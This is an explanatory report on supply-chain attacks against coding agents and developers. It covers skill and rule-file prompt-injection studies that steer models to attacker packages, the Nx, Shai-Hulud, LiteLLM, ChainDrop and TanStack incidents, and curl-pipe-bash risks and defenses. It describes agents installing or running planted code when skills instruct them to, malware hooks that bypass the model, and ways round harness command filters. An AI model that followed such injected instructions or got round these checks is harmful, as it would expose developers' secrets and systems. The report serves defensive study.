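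In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill can make a model choose an attacker's package during ordinary programming tasks. In most tests, the skill promoted `awesome_request` as a substitute for `requests`, a popular Python package for web requests. The simplest version of the skill just recommended the attacker's package. For a stronger version, one model wrote additions in the style of a company security policy, tried them on the target model and reused the arguments that worked.

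On prompts about well-established packages, the plain recommendation succeeded 7 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and 87.5 percent with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The optimized skill raised these rates to 79 and 100 percent. On older questions from Stack Overflow, the optimized skill succeeded less often, at 39 and 62 percent.

How often the plain skill worked depended on the package name, in a way that fits Bagmar and Saraf's results. When the skill recommended the misspelling `requets`, the 32B model used it in only 9 percent of answers, apparently because it corrected the name to `requests`. It used the meaningless name `dhskhdjn` in 47 percent. Recognizing misspellings is little help against a false name that doesn't resemble a real package's. With the optimized skill, the attack succeeded every time with either name.

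In this study, the researchers tested five open models with at most 32 billion parameters each, and checked only which packages the answers named, without installing anything. Their search for effective wording did not optimize for stealth, but most of the eight scanning tools still missed the optimized skills or rated them low risk. Two tools detected them, including one that ran the skill in a sandbox. After the researchers used those two tools' reports to revise a skill, one tool no longer flagged it and the other rated it only suspicious. The revised skill still succeeded 66 percent of the time.

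In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents install and run false packages. They set up a local copy of PyPI that included false packages such as `numpy_hl`, then added an optimized instruction to a rule file. Across five open models in the OpenHands harness, agents imported the false package in an average of 79 percent of tasks, and the planted code ran in 68 percent. With a handwritten instruction, the rates were 15 and 11 percent. For these tests, the researchers had optimized the instruction on the same model and harness they then attacked, which a real attacker couldn't always do.

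Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*. They hid harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of skills, where an agent would copy it as part of its work. They wrote 81 such skills, used a model to expand the set to 1,070, and tested them all on eight pairings of harness and model. Nearly half of the skills tampered with package sources or registry settings, and the rest carried out other attacks, such as stealing secrets or installing a backdoor.

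Depending on the pairing, the agent wrote out or ran the harmful code in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of trials. Three models took part in two harnesses each, and the share of trials in which the code actually ran again depended on both:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 27.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 25.5% |

The last figure is a minimum, because technical errors ended 64.5 percent of those trials. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model makes the harness's protections nearly redundant, but in their data Sonnet ran the harmful code more than four times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. Hiding the code in examples made a small difference in Claude Code with Sonnet, where plain instructions to do harm never worked. All of these rates apply only after the user has installed the malicious skill and the agent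 has loaded it.

Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its code. Its nine lines added an extra registry to pip's settings and turned off certificate checks for that registry. The models treated this as a normal part of setting up Python. The setting remains after the session ends, so pip may also check the attacker's registry during later installs, even if the commands name only ordinary packages.

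A sandbox doesn't necessarily prevent this. In its automatic mode, Codex CLI created similar settings files for pip and npm without breaking any sandbox rules, because the files were in the project folder, where the agent was allowed to write.

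## What have malicious packages done on machines where agents work?

In the attacks described so far, the agent installs a package, or uses a registry, that the developer never meant to trust. An agent can also request the right package and still get malware if an attacker has gained the ability to publish new versions of it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts such takeovers with most malware on the registry, which attackers upload as new packages, often under lookalike names. Checking for misspelled names does not catch a takeover, and a package's popularity is no reassurance, because popular packages are the most valuable to take over.

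### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a set of build tools for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, by Strumpflohner of the Nx team, explains how the attackers got in through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, for a repository. One workflow checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that other people propose to a project. It put each title into a shell command without cleaning it first, so the attackers wrote shell commands into a title and the workflow ran them. The workflow also had write access to the repository, which the attackers used to create a branch containing a malicious script and start the project's publishing workflow on that branch. The script then sent them the npm token that Nx used for its releases.

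According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the Nx team tried to revert the flawed workflow on August 22, but it remained accessible. The attackers took the token on August 24 and published their versions of nx and several related packages on August 26.

A postinstall script in these versions searched the machine for secrets. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), it ran only on Linux and macOS and looked for cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, `.env` files (where many projects keep their keys) and saved logins for GitHub and npm. It also tried to use AI command-line tools that the developer had installed, such as Claude and Gemini. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, calls this the first known case of malware using such tools. They are attractive to an attacker because an installed agent can already read the developer's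 files and could recognize a secret in a place the attacker hadn't thought to list. But Strumpflohner describes these only as attempts, so it is unclear how much the AI tools contributed to the thefts.

The script used GitHub's command-line tool to upload what it found to a public GitHub repository. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package* estimates from the number of these repositories that the attack affected about 1,400 developers. The packages were online for about four hours. Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 5,500 private repositories belonging to over 400 users and organizations.

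### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

The Nx attackers had to publish their malicious versions themselves. Less than three weeks later, GitHub, which owns npm, learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm that published malicious versions on its own. A worm is a program that spreads without anyone directing it.

A worm can spread through npm because maintainers often use publishing tokens, secrets that allow a program to release new versions of their packages. The cycle works like this:

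1. A maintainer's laptop, or a build server that releases packages, installs an infected package, and the install script runs.
2. The script finds a publishing token and asks the registry which packages the token's owner can publish.
3. It downloads each of those packages, adds a copy of itself and an install script, and publishes the result as a new version.
4. Other projects install the new version because it fits the range in their manifests. If one of those machines also holds a publishing token, the cycle starts again.

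A victim who doesn't maintain any npm packages can still lose secrets, but the worm can't spread further through npm from that machine. It can still reach many projects through a few maintainers, because so many projects depend on the same packages.

The September worm entered through compromised maintainer accounts and ran from postinstall scripts, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. The worm published stolen data in public GitHub repositories. In its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised companies to block webhook.site, which anyone can use to receive data sent over the web.

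A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, followed in November. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) lists its distinctive methods. Shai-Hulud 2.0 ran from a preinstall script, which starts before npm has finished installing anything, so the theft could succeed even if the installation later failed. It ran its main program with Bun, an alternative to Node.js. On GitHub Actions, it searched the memory of the process running the job. That memory holds every secret the workflow has received, including those never written to a file or log. Like the first version, it sent stolen data out through GitHub.

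### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models. The project scanned its code with Trivy, a security tool that had been compromised, and PyPI traces the takeover of LiteLLM to a publishing token exposed that way. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a longer campaign that had already hit Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx, and that reached the PyPI package telnyx three days later. Like the npm worms, the campaign depended on tokens stolen from one project's users and build servers, which can give access to the next project.

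On March 24, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and keys to the three largest cloud services. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks official but didn't belong to the project.

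The two versions started the malware differently. In 1.82.7, it was in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files every time it starts and runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Starting any Python program in an environment with 1.82.8 installed would therefore also start the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Refusing source distributions would not have blocked this version, because it was a wheel.

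According to LiteLLM's notice, the two malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which has the upload records, puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes. About half of that time passed before the first report, and the rest between that report and the quarantine. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times during this period. PyPI compares this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concludes that 40 to 50 percent of all installs had no pinned version and took the newest one. There may be fewer victims than downloads, because one build server can download a package many times a day. The official Docker image was unaffected because it used pinned versions.

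The attack might have lasted longer without a bug that made the malware start copies of itself in an endless loop. This crashed a machine and led to the malware's discovery, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Callum McMahon, who reported it to PyPI, used Claude to investigate. In *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026), Willison quotes the part of the investigation where Claude downloaded a fresh copy of the package into an isolated container and found the malicious file. So a model can identify such malware once somebody has a reason to look.

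### ChainDrop, August 2026

ChainDrop, a descendant of Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on npm on August 4, 2026. It started with keyv, a small storage library with over 150 million downloads a week, which many projects install only because another package depends on it. The maintainer's GitHub account and repositories later became unavailable. The most complete report is Likhith's, written for StepSecurity. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, but it ran the malware itself and published detailed records.

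The attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account, added the malware to his repositories and let the projects' own release workflows publish it. As a result, keyv 6.0.0 came with a valid attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build system had produced it. The release left the library's working code unchanged and differed from the previous one only in two new files and a few lines in package.json, including a preinstall script.

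That script downloaded Bun from its official GitHub page and used it to run the main program. The program copied all environment variables, which in the running example would include the GitHub token and the cloud key. It also checked about 140 locations for saved secrets, including the files where Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep their logins. The malware got its list of destination addresses from the Ethereum blockchain, where the attackers could update it at any time. It then sent the encrypted data to `npm-cache.com`. It could also store stolen data in new GitHub repositories, so part of the traffic went to a site most companies allow.

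The first package infected by the worm itself appeared about three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20 UTC, less than four hours after the attack began, StepSecurity had counted 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages. The attacker had published 11 of these packages through the maintainer's workflows, and the worm had published the other 433 with credentials stolen from at least a dozen organizations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports over 400 packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,300, which counts versions, not packages.

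npm withdrew keyv 6.0.0 after about an hour and 40 minutes. Some of the later packages stayed up much longer, and at 18:10 UTC two of them were still the version that npm would install by default.

The enormous download figures show only how far ChainDrop could have spread. To gauge its actual spread, StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public workflow runs for connections to `npm-cache.com`. Excluding the company's own tests, it found ten, all from Backstage, an open-source developer portal. That is a small share, but the search covered only projects that use StepSecurity's monitoring and did not include laptops.

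The attack never changed Backstage's lockfile. The lockfile didn't apply to the affected jobs because they were tests that create a new application from a template and install the latest version of every dependency. A coding agent does much the same when a developer asks it to start a new project.

### Attacks since September 2026

Takeovers have continued through the autumn, several of them involving tools for building or running agents:

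- In early September, the security company Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases, as Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported. npm's malware scanning had missed it.
- Later that month, attackers took over packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, lists a plugin for the assistant OpenClaw among them. The packages installed programs that stole developers' secrets.
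- In October, version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's npm package carried a ChainDrop payload, according to Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026).

Other recent attacks spread malware without taking over packages. In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a campaign that spread through source repositories. The latest case, from December, is a group of eight malicious PyPI packages that used other Python packages to unlock hidden malware, according to The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026). This design could make each package look harmless to a scanner that examines it alone.

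### Malware that returns in the next session

An install script usually runs once, so deleting the installed packages or the whole virtual machine removes the malware unless it has saved itself somewhere else. The Nx malware left a shutdown command in the shell's startup files, so the computer turned off whenever the developer opened a new terminal.

ChainDrop used the configuration files of coding tools to run its malware. Half an hour before releasing keyv 6.0.0, the attacker added two such files to the keyv repository. `.claude/settings.json` defined a hook that runs at the start of every Claude Code session, and `.vscode/tasks.json` defined a task that VS Code runs when someone opens the folder. Each started a copy of the malware stored in the repository. A developer who cloned keyv and opened it could therefore be infected without installing any package. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026),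 an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes the same hooks.

The worm then used a victim's stolen GitHub token to add the files to every suitable branch of the repositories it could reach. It listed the commit author as "claude", so a colleague skimming the history could easily mistake the change for an agent's work.

This method has several advantages for an attacker. The files spread through ordinary use of Git and remain after npm has removed the malicious package. The harness runs hooks directly, without going through the model, so the model's ability to spot attacks doesn't help. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover hooks either, so malware that ran inside the sandbox during an install could run outside it in a later session if it managed to add a hook to the repository.

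Instead of planting commands in a hook, an attacker could plant instructions in a rule file, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. This works only if the model follows the instructions, whereas a hook doesn't depend on that. The hooks in ChainDrop prove that the attackers intended to reinfect machines, but they don't establish how many were reinfected.

ChainDrop is also harder to clean up than most attacks. The worm installed a background program that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and ran more code from the attackers if someone had revoked it. In *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026), Marinho therefore warns against the usual first step of revoking stolen tokens immediately. Likhith advises developers to remove the background program first and then replace their secrets. They also need to check every branch for the planted files, which may remain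 on other branches even if the main branch is clean.

### Did agents install any of this malware?

These attacks reached machines where people use coding agents. The Nx malware tried to run agents, and ChainDrop stole agents' logins and planted hooks for them. But none of this shows that an agent ran the command that installed the malware. The confirmed victims are mostly developers and build servers, and a registry's download count doesn't separate downloads by people, scripts and agents.

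Two incidents come closer to an agent installing malware itself. According to LiteLLM's notice, agent frameworks and MCP servers (programs that give agents extra tools) may have pulled in the malicious versions as a transitive dependency. The package would then be part of the agent's software, but the agent needn't have chosen to install it. In the Nx case, according to Safety's timeline, the project's VS Code extension installed malicious versions automatically. Nobody asked it to, but it was an ordinary editor extension rather than a language model.

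There are still reasons to expect agents to be more exposed than people, some better supported than others.

The best-supported claim about agents is that they install new releases quickly. Each of these attacks did most of its damage within a few hours, so a machine's exposure depended mainly on whether it fetched the newest version in that time. An agent that looks up the latest release, as Sharma and colleagues observed Claude Opus 5.5 doing, would have fetched the malicious LiteLLM version on March 24. People and build scripts also do this, as PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50 percent shows, and it is unclear how much more often agents do it. An agent that creates many projects a day would have more chances to install a malicious release.

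Automatic approval probably made little difference to the installs themselves. A developer asked to approve `pip install litellm` would have seen the correct name of a well-known package and would have had no reason to refuse. Approval could matter more when malware starts an agent, as in the Nx attack. An agent that needs permission to read files outside the project might stop, while one with automatic approval would keep searching. The published accounts of the Nx attack don't establish how often either happened.

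When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to notice that something might be wrong. McMahon investigated LiteLLM because a machine crashed, and PyPI received 13 reports from users before the attack was over. An agent working alone on a cloud server might just restart after a crash and try again. This argument rests on a few anecdotes, and the Backstage case is partly evidence against it. Backstage's test jobs ran ChainDrop with nobody watching, and the malware contacted the attackers' server. StepSecurity found no evidence of lost credentials, because the workflows used no stored secrets and their only token expired when each job ended.

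## Why is a script piped from the web harder to check than a package?

Investigators could reconstruct the attacks on LiteLLM and keyv largely because registries keep records. PyPI had a record of the two malicious versions of LiteLLM, including when they appeared and how often users downloaded them. Running a command such as `curl https://tool.example/install.sh | bash` creates no comparable public record.

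Legitimate documentation often includes commands that pipe a script from the web into a shell. Push Security's *InstallFix* names Homebrew, Rust and Bun among the hundreds of developer tools whose instructions recommend them. Li and colleagues found working commands of this kind in the instructions of 445 ClawHub skills, 192 of them under an installation heading. An agent therefore can't treat every such command as a sign of an attack.

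| Property | Package from a registry | Script piped into bash |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A version number that nobody can reuse for different code | Whatever the server sends at that moment |
| Recorded hash | In the lockfile, if there is one | None, unless the user finds one elsewhere |
| Public history | Earlier versions and their release dates | Sometimes a source repository, but nothing ties the download to it |
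| Removal | The registry can withdraw a bad version for everyone | Only the site's owner or hosting company can take it down |
| Waiting period | The package manager can refuse very new versions | There is no independent publication date to check |
| Later audit | Name, version and hash identify what ran | Bash keeps no copy of the script |

Attackers pipe downloads into a shell to avoid writing files, according to Elastic's *Payload Downloaded by Interpreter and Piped to Interpreter*, a guide to one of the company's detection rules. This helps them hide. An agent's transcript would show the command and its output, but not the script.

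A package loses these advantages if it downloads a script itself. OSV's *MAL-2026-6576* (2026) describes a package whose command-line program fetched a script and passed it to bash or PowerShell without checking a hash or signature. The entry lists the package's version, 1.0.0, but that doesn't identify which script the server sent.

### What an encrypted connection proves

An `https` address assures the user that the server has a certificate for that domain and that nobody along the way can read or change the download. But the certificate doesn't cover the script itself, so the user can't tell from it whether other people received the same script, whether it matches the one somebody reviewed yesterday, or whether the site's owner put it there.

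The standard example is the 2021 attack on Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program's code is covered by tests. As *The curl | sh install line is a supply-chain decision* (2026) recounts, an attacker obtained a storage credential and used it to add one line to a script that customers ran on their build servers. The line sent the servers' environment variables to the attacker. Encrypting the download did not protect customers, because the altered script came from the same location as the real one. The attack lasted for months, and the attacker restored the original script during audits. It ended after a customer compared the script's hash with the published one.

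The script may not come from the domain shown in the command. Many install commands include curl's `-L` option, which follows redirects. If the vendor's site has a page that redirects visitors to any address they supply, an attacker can write a command that shows the vendor's domain but downloads the script from another.

### One address, several scripts

Reading a script in a browser before running the command isn't enough, because the server can send curl a different script. Eldredge demonstrates this in *One way "curl pipe sh" install scripts can be dangerous*. His server chooses which script to send by reading the user agent, a line in which a program identifies itself. Printing curl's output on the screen reveals the substituted script.

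In 2016, a programmer who signs as Phil published a server that gets around that check too. It relies on the fact that bash runs each command before it reads the next:

1. The server sends the start of a script, which contains a command that takes a few seconds.
2. It follows this with blocks of meaningless filler and times how long each one takes to send.
3. If curl is saving or printing the download, the filler flows steadily. If curl is feeding bash, bash stops reading while it runs the slow command. The buffers between the two machines fill up, and the server has to wait.
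4. If the server sees one delay of more than two seconds and otherwise steady timing, it sends a malicious ending. If not, it sends a harmless one.

An agent that downloads the script, reads it and then runs the original piped command can therefore approve one script and execute another. Phil's server also worked over encrypted connections. Such timing tricks may be rare in practice, since checking the user agent is easier. The package in OSV's entry identified itself to its server as PowerShell on Windows and as curl elsewhere, which the entry calls typical of servers that deliver malware.

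Because bash starts running a script before the download ends, even a script with no malicious code can do damage. If the connection drops, bash has already run the first part and may also run an incomplete last line. A command to delete `~/.tool/cache` could be cut off after `~/`, and would then delete the user's entire home directory. Developers can prevent this by putting the whole script inside a function and calling it on the last line, so that a partial download does nothing. This does not protect against a server that sends malicious code.

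### "You already trust the vendor"

Defenders of piping scripts into bash point out that the user is about to run the vendor's program anyway. Varda (2015) made this case in *Is curl|bash insecure?* for Sandstorm, a platform that ran each web app in a sandbox. He wrote that a piped script can do anything the user can do, but so can any other software installed on a traditional Unix system, and that most package managers run scripts from packages during installation. The programmer Tournoij adds that few people audit the build files of a project they clone and compile, though these files are a good place to hide malicious commands. He sees little sense in refusing to run the installer but agreeing to run the program.

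This is a good answer to the complaint that a malicious vendor could supply a malicious script, because that vendor could steal the developer's GitHub token just as easily through the program itself. It is a weaker answer to the Codecov attack, in which an outsider changed an honest vendor's script. Both defenders partly accept this. Tournoij prefers packages where they exist because of their checksums, signatures and auditing, and Varda's company began signing its installer the day he published his defense. Varda also noted that npm relied only on HTTPS to protect downloads, but npm lockfiles now record hashes.

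The defense also assumes that a person chose the vendor. Suppose the README of the web project in the running example includes a piped script to install a helper tool. The developer chose to clone the project but may never have heard of the tool's maker, and the agent has only the README's recommendation. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a README with instructions to also run a script from the attacker's site for "best performance". Nobody has decided to trust that site. The same is true of an unfamiliar package in the README, but the agent can at least look up the package's age, earlier versions and known problems.

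### Agents sent to malicious install pages

Attackers have already used skills to send agents to such scripts. In February 2026, Trend Micro described 39 skills for the OpenClaw assistant that supposedly required a separate command-line tool. The skills contained only a link to a page with an install command. The agent opened the page and, if the model complied, ran the command, which fetched a program that stole passwords and documents from Macs. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the tool silently or kept asking the user to install it. Both models are now old, and Trend Micro does not report how many trials it ran.

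Unit 42 found the same method still in use in May, in two skills that posed as assistants for financial traders. The skills sent the agent to a text-sharing site that held the install command in Base64, which encodes readable text as a string of letters and digits. ClawHub's automated audit passed one skill and returned no verdict on the other. Because the command is on another site, an audit of the skill has little to find, and the attacker can later change the linked page without touching the skill.

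Search results can also lead to malicious install commands, though the evidence so far concerns people rather than agents. In March 2026, Push Security found that attackers were using Google ads to promote near-perfect copies of Claude Code's installation page. The main difference was that the install commands fetched password-stealing malware. The pages spread only through ads, so an agent whose search tool leaves out ads might not have seen them, but an agent that reached one would have found the same convincing instructions.

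### How harnesses treat piped scripts

Current harnesses vary in how much they single out these commands. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for curl and wget (a similar download tool) unless the user has already allowed them. But interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, where a second model reviews commands in place of the user, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. That model's default rules block commands that download and execute code, such as `curl | bash`. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

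The default rules Willison quotes are more lenient toward packages than toward piped scripts. They allow `npm install` and `pip install -r requirements.txt` if the agent hasn't changed the manifest during the session. In the running example, the reviewing model should therefore stop the README's piped script but allow an install from the manifest, even though strangers wrote both.

OpenAI's Codex has a broader rule when it runs inside the editor VS Code, where by default it requires approval before any use of the internet, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Users can let an automatic reviewer make these decisions, or choose a "Full Access" setting that requires no approval.

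A fixed rule is more predictable than a model's judgment but easier to get around. Monperrus built a hook for Claude Code that parses each shell command and blocks any that pipe curl or wget into a shell. It stopped all five piped commands he tried. He notes that an agent can still save the script and run it in a second command. The rule would also miss the command in Trend Micro's case, which decoded a Base64 string and piped the result into bash. The word "curl" appeared only after decoding, so a developer asked to approve the command wouldn't have seen it.

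### A safer route, step by step

Suppose the developer does want the helper tool, and its maker publishes the script's SHA-256 hash somewhere other than the download site. On Linux, the agent could replace the piped command with four separate ones:

```
curl -fsSL https://tool.example/install.sh -o install.sh
echo "HASH  install.sh" | sha256sum --check
cat -v install.sh
unshare --map-root-user --net bash install.sh
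```

The first command saves the script to a file without running it. This prevents partial execution and ensures that the agent runs the same file it reads, even if the server sends others a different one. But saving a malicious script doesn't make it safer. Kicksecure's *curl bash pipe* points out that downloading a script and running it unread is no better than piping it.

The agent should **compare the script's hash** with the published value (`HASH`) and stop if they differ. This step would have caught the Codecov attack. If the hash comes from the same server as the script, an attacker who can change one can change the other and defeat the check. Agents are especially likely to use such a hash, because they may take both the command and the hash from the same README. The check also can't detect a script that was already malicious when its author published the hash. Many vendors don't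 publish a hash at all.

An attacker who controls the server can't produce a valid digital signature without the signing key. But the user needs to get the vendor's public key from a separate source, because the attacker could replace a key hosted on the same server.

Reading the script lets the agent or developer look for commands that read secrets, change startup files or contact unexpected servers. But what appears on the screen may differ from what is in the file. *s/party/hack like it's 1999* (Wilk, 2016) quotes a demonstration of a script that looks harmless when printed in a terminal but does something else when run. Printing the file with `cat -v` exposes tricks like this that rely on control characters, because it makes most of those characters visible. Reading can still miss disguised code, and comments in the script could contain a prompt injection aimed at the agent.

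The last command starts bash with no network connection, on systems that allow this, so the script can't send out the GitHub token or the cloud key while it runs. It can still read and change files, including adding code to startup files that would run later with the network available.

Many installers will fail at this last step, because their main purpose is to download the actual program. The script's hash doesn't cover those downloads, so the agent has to find each one in the script and check it separately. If the script fetches the "latest" version of a program, it can install different code tomorrow while its own hash stays the same.

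Checking the script also reveals little about what will run afterward. The Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm piped Bun's official installer from curl into bash. The installer was genuine, so it could have passed both the hash check and a careful reading. The harm came from the program that the worm then ran with Bun.

An agent can often avoid much of this work. BoostSecurity recommends using a package manager where possible, or fetching the script from its public repository instead of a custom domain that redirects there. If the agent requests the file from a specific commit, it gets a fixed version with a visible history, though any programs the script downloads still need their own checks.

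## What does proof of a package's origin show?

Registries record a hash for every package, and npm and PyPI have added evidence of the source code and build system a package came from. Each kind of evidence stops a different attack.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If a lockfile records a package's hash, npm computes the hash of the download and stops if the two differ. pip does the same if the requirements file lists hashes, which is optional. This check catches a file that someone swapped after the developer recorded the hash, whether on the registry, a mirror or the way to the developer's machine.

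A recorded hash doesn't help with new versions, because the lockfile has no entry for them yet. When a team updates a dependency, the lockfile records the hash of whatever the registry sends, good or bad. Cubist's *Verifying npm package integrity with CI pipeline attestations* notes that past problems have come from updates.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. npm signs the name, version and hash of each package it distributes, and anyone can check the signature with npm's public key. A copy altered on a mirror fails this check, even the first time a developer installs the package. But npm signs whatever a publisher uploads, including malware from an attacker with a stolen token, so its signature proves that a package came from the registry but not who wrote it.

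### Trusted publishing

Stolen publishing tokens made the attacks on Nx and LiteLLM possible, and the Shai-Hulud worms spread with them. Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without storing such a token. npm has offered it since July 2025, and PyPI had it earlier. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains how it works on npm:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
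2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
3. The workflow sends this token to npm, which compares it with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

If a project uses trusted publishing and has deleted its old npm tokens, a thief who copies every file on a maintainer's laptop won't find a token there. But until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted-publishing configuration per package. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), some maintainers with separate workflows for stable and test releases therefore kept a long-lived token for the releases that the configuration didn't cover.

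Trusted publishing also makes the build system a more valuable target, since any code that runs inside the release workflow may be able to publish. Partly for this reason, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor authentication, as the most secure option for many projects. It argues that a build system has more opaque parts and that a compromise there can do more damage. The foundation admits that publishing by hand can slow larger teams and requires maintainers to look after their own credentials.

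### Provenance attestations and Sigstore

A provenance attestation gives the person installing a package the same information about its origin that trusted publishing gives the registry. It is a signed record of the package's hash, source repository, commit and build workflow. npm generates one automatically when a project uses trusted publishing.

The signatures come from Sigstore, an open-source project that saves maintainers from guarding a signing key for years. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the workflow's identity token and issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. The workflow signs the attestation, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Maintainers can search this log for releases they didn't make.

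An attestation exposes uploads that bypass a project's build system. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, could not have produced an attestation naming LiteLLM's repository and release workflow. A package manager that required one would therefore have rejected both versions.

### The build levels of SLSA

How much an attestation proves depends on how well the build system is protected. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard grades this protection.

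| Build level | Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong source; anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Forged records and changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Interference from other builds, and theft of the signing key |

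npm's built-in attestations reach level 2, according to SLSA. The difference between levels 2 and 3 mattered a great deal in May 2026.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages. All 84 versions had valid attestations, and OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the official advisory, confirms that npm accepted them under the project's genuine trusted-publishing identity.

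The SLSA project's analysis traces the attack through three weaknesses:

- One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions.
- The attacker's code put altered files into a build cache, which stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. The release workflow used the same cache.
- When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. The attacker's code then took the job's identity token and used it to publish to npm.

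The maintainers themselves triggered the last stage of the attack. In the project's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, Tanner Linsley of TanStack writes that the attacker filled the cache in the morning, then removed all changes from the pull request and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged two unrelated fixes, and each merge started the release workflow.

The malware had broken the project's tests, so that workflow never reached its publishing step, but the malware published the packages anyway. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

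TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who described it publicly at about 19:50. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. The malicious versions stayed available until npm's security team took them down.

Installing one of the packages ran a program that collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, then tried to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, as the Shai-Hulud worms had done. According to SLSA's analysis, the campaign affected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that it also reached PyPI. Grafana Labs, which used TanStack's packages, says in *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026)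 that the damage was limited to its GitHub environment and that nobody gained access to customers' production systems.

### Why the attestations were valid

The attestations were accurate, because the packages did come from a GitHub build machine running TanStack's release workflow on the main branch of its repository. A check for the expected repository, workflow and branch would therefore have passed, as it would for a genuine release. As StepSecurity told Infosecurity Magazine, provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended.

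StepSecurity and others also described the attestations as level 3. SLSA's analysis rejects this, because level 3 requires the build service to guarantee three kinds of isolation:

- One build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build cannot reach the service's secrets, such as the key that signs attestations.
- One build cannot change the environment of a later one.

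TanStack had none of the three protections. A level 3 service would have kept the altered files out of the release workflow, so this particular attack would have failed.

That is a good defense of the standard, but it offers little to a developer installing packages today. npm's own attestations stop at level 2, so a rule requiring level 3 would reject every package that relies on them. On GitHub, a project can currently reach level 3 by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing its own, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. Isolation between builds also doesn't protect against a malicious dependency that the build openly loads as an input.

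Both workflow runs failed, yet new packages appeared on npm while they were running, a sign of trouble that the attestations didn't show. SLSA's analysis estimates that an alert for this combination would have exposed the attack within minutes. The standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether a run succeeded.

### Changes at GitHub and TanStack

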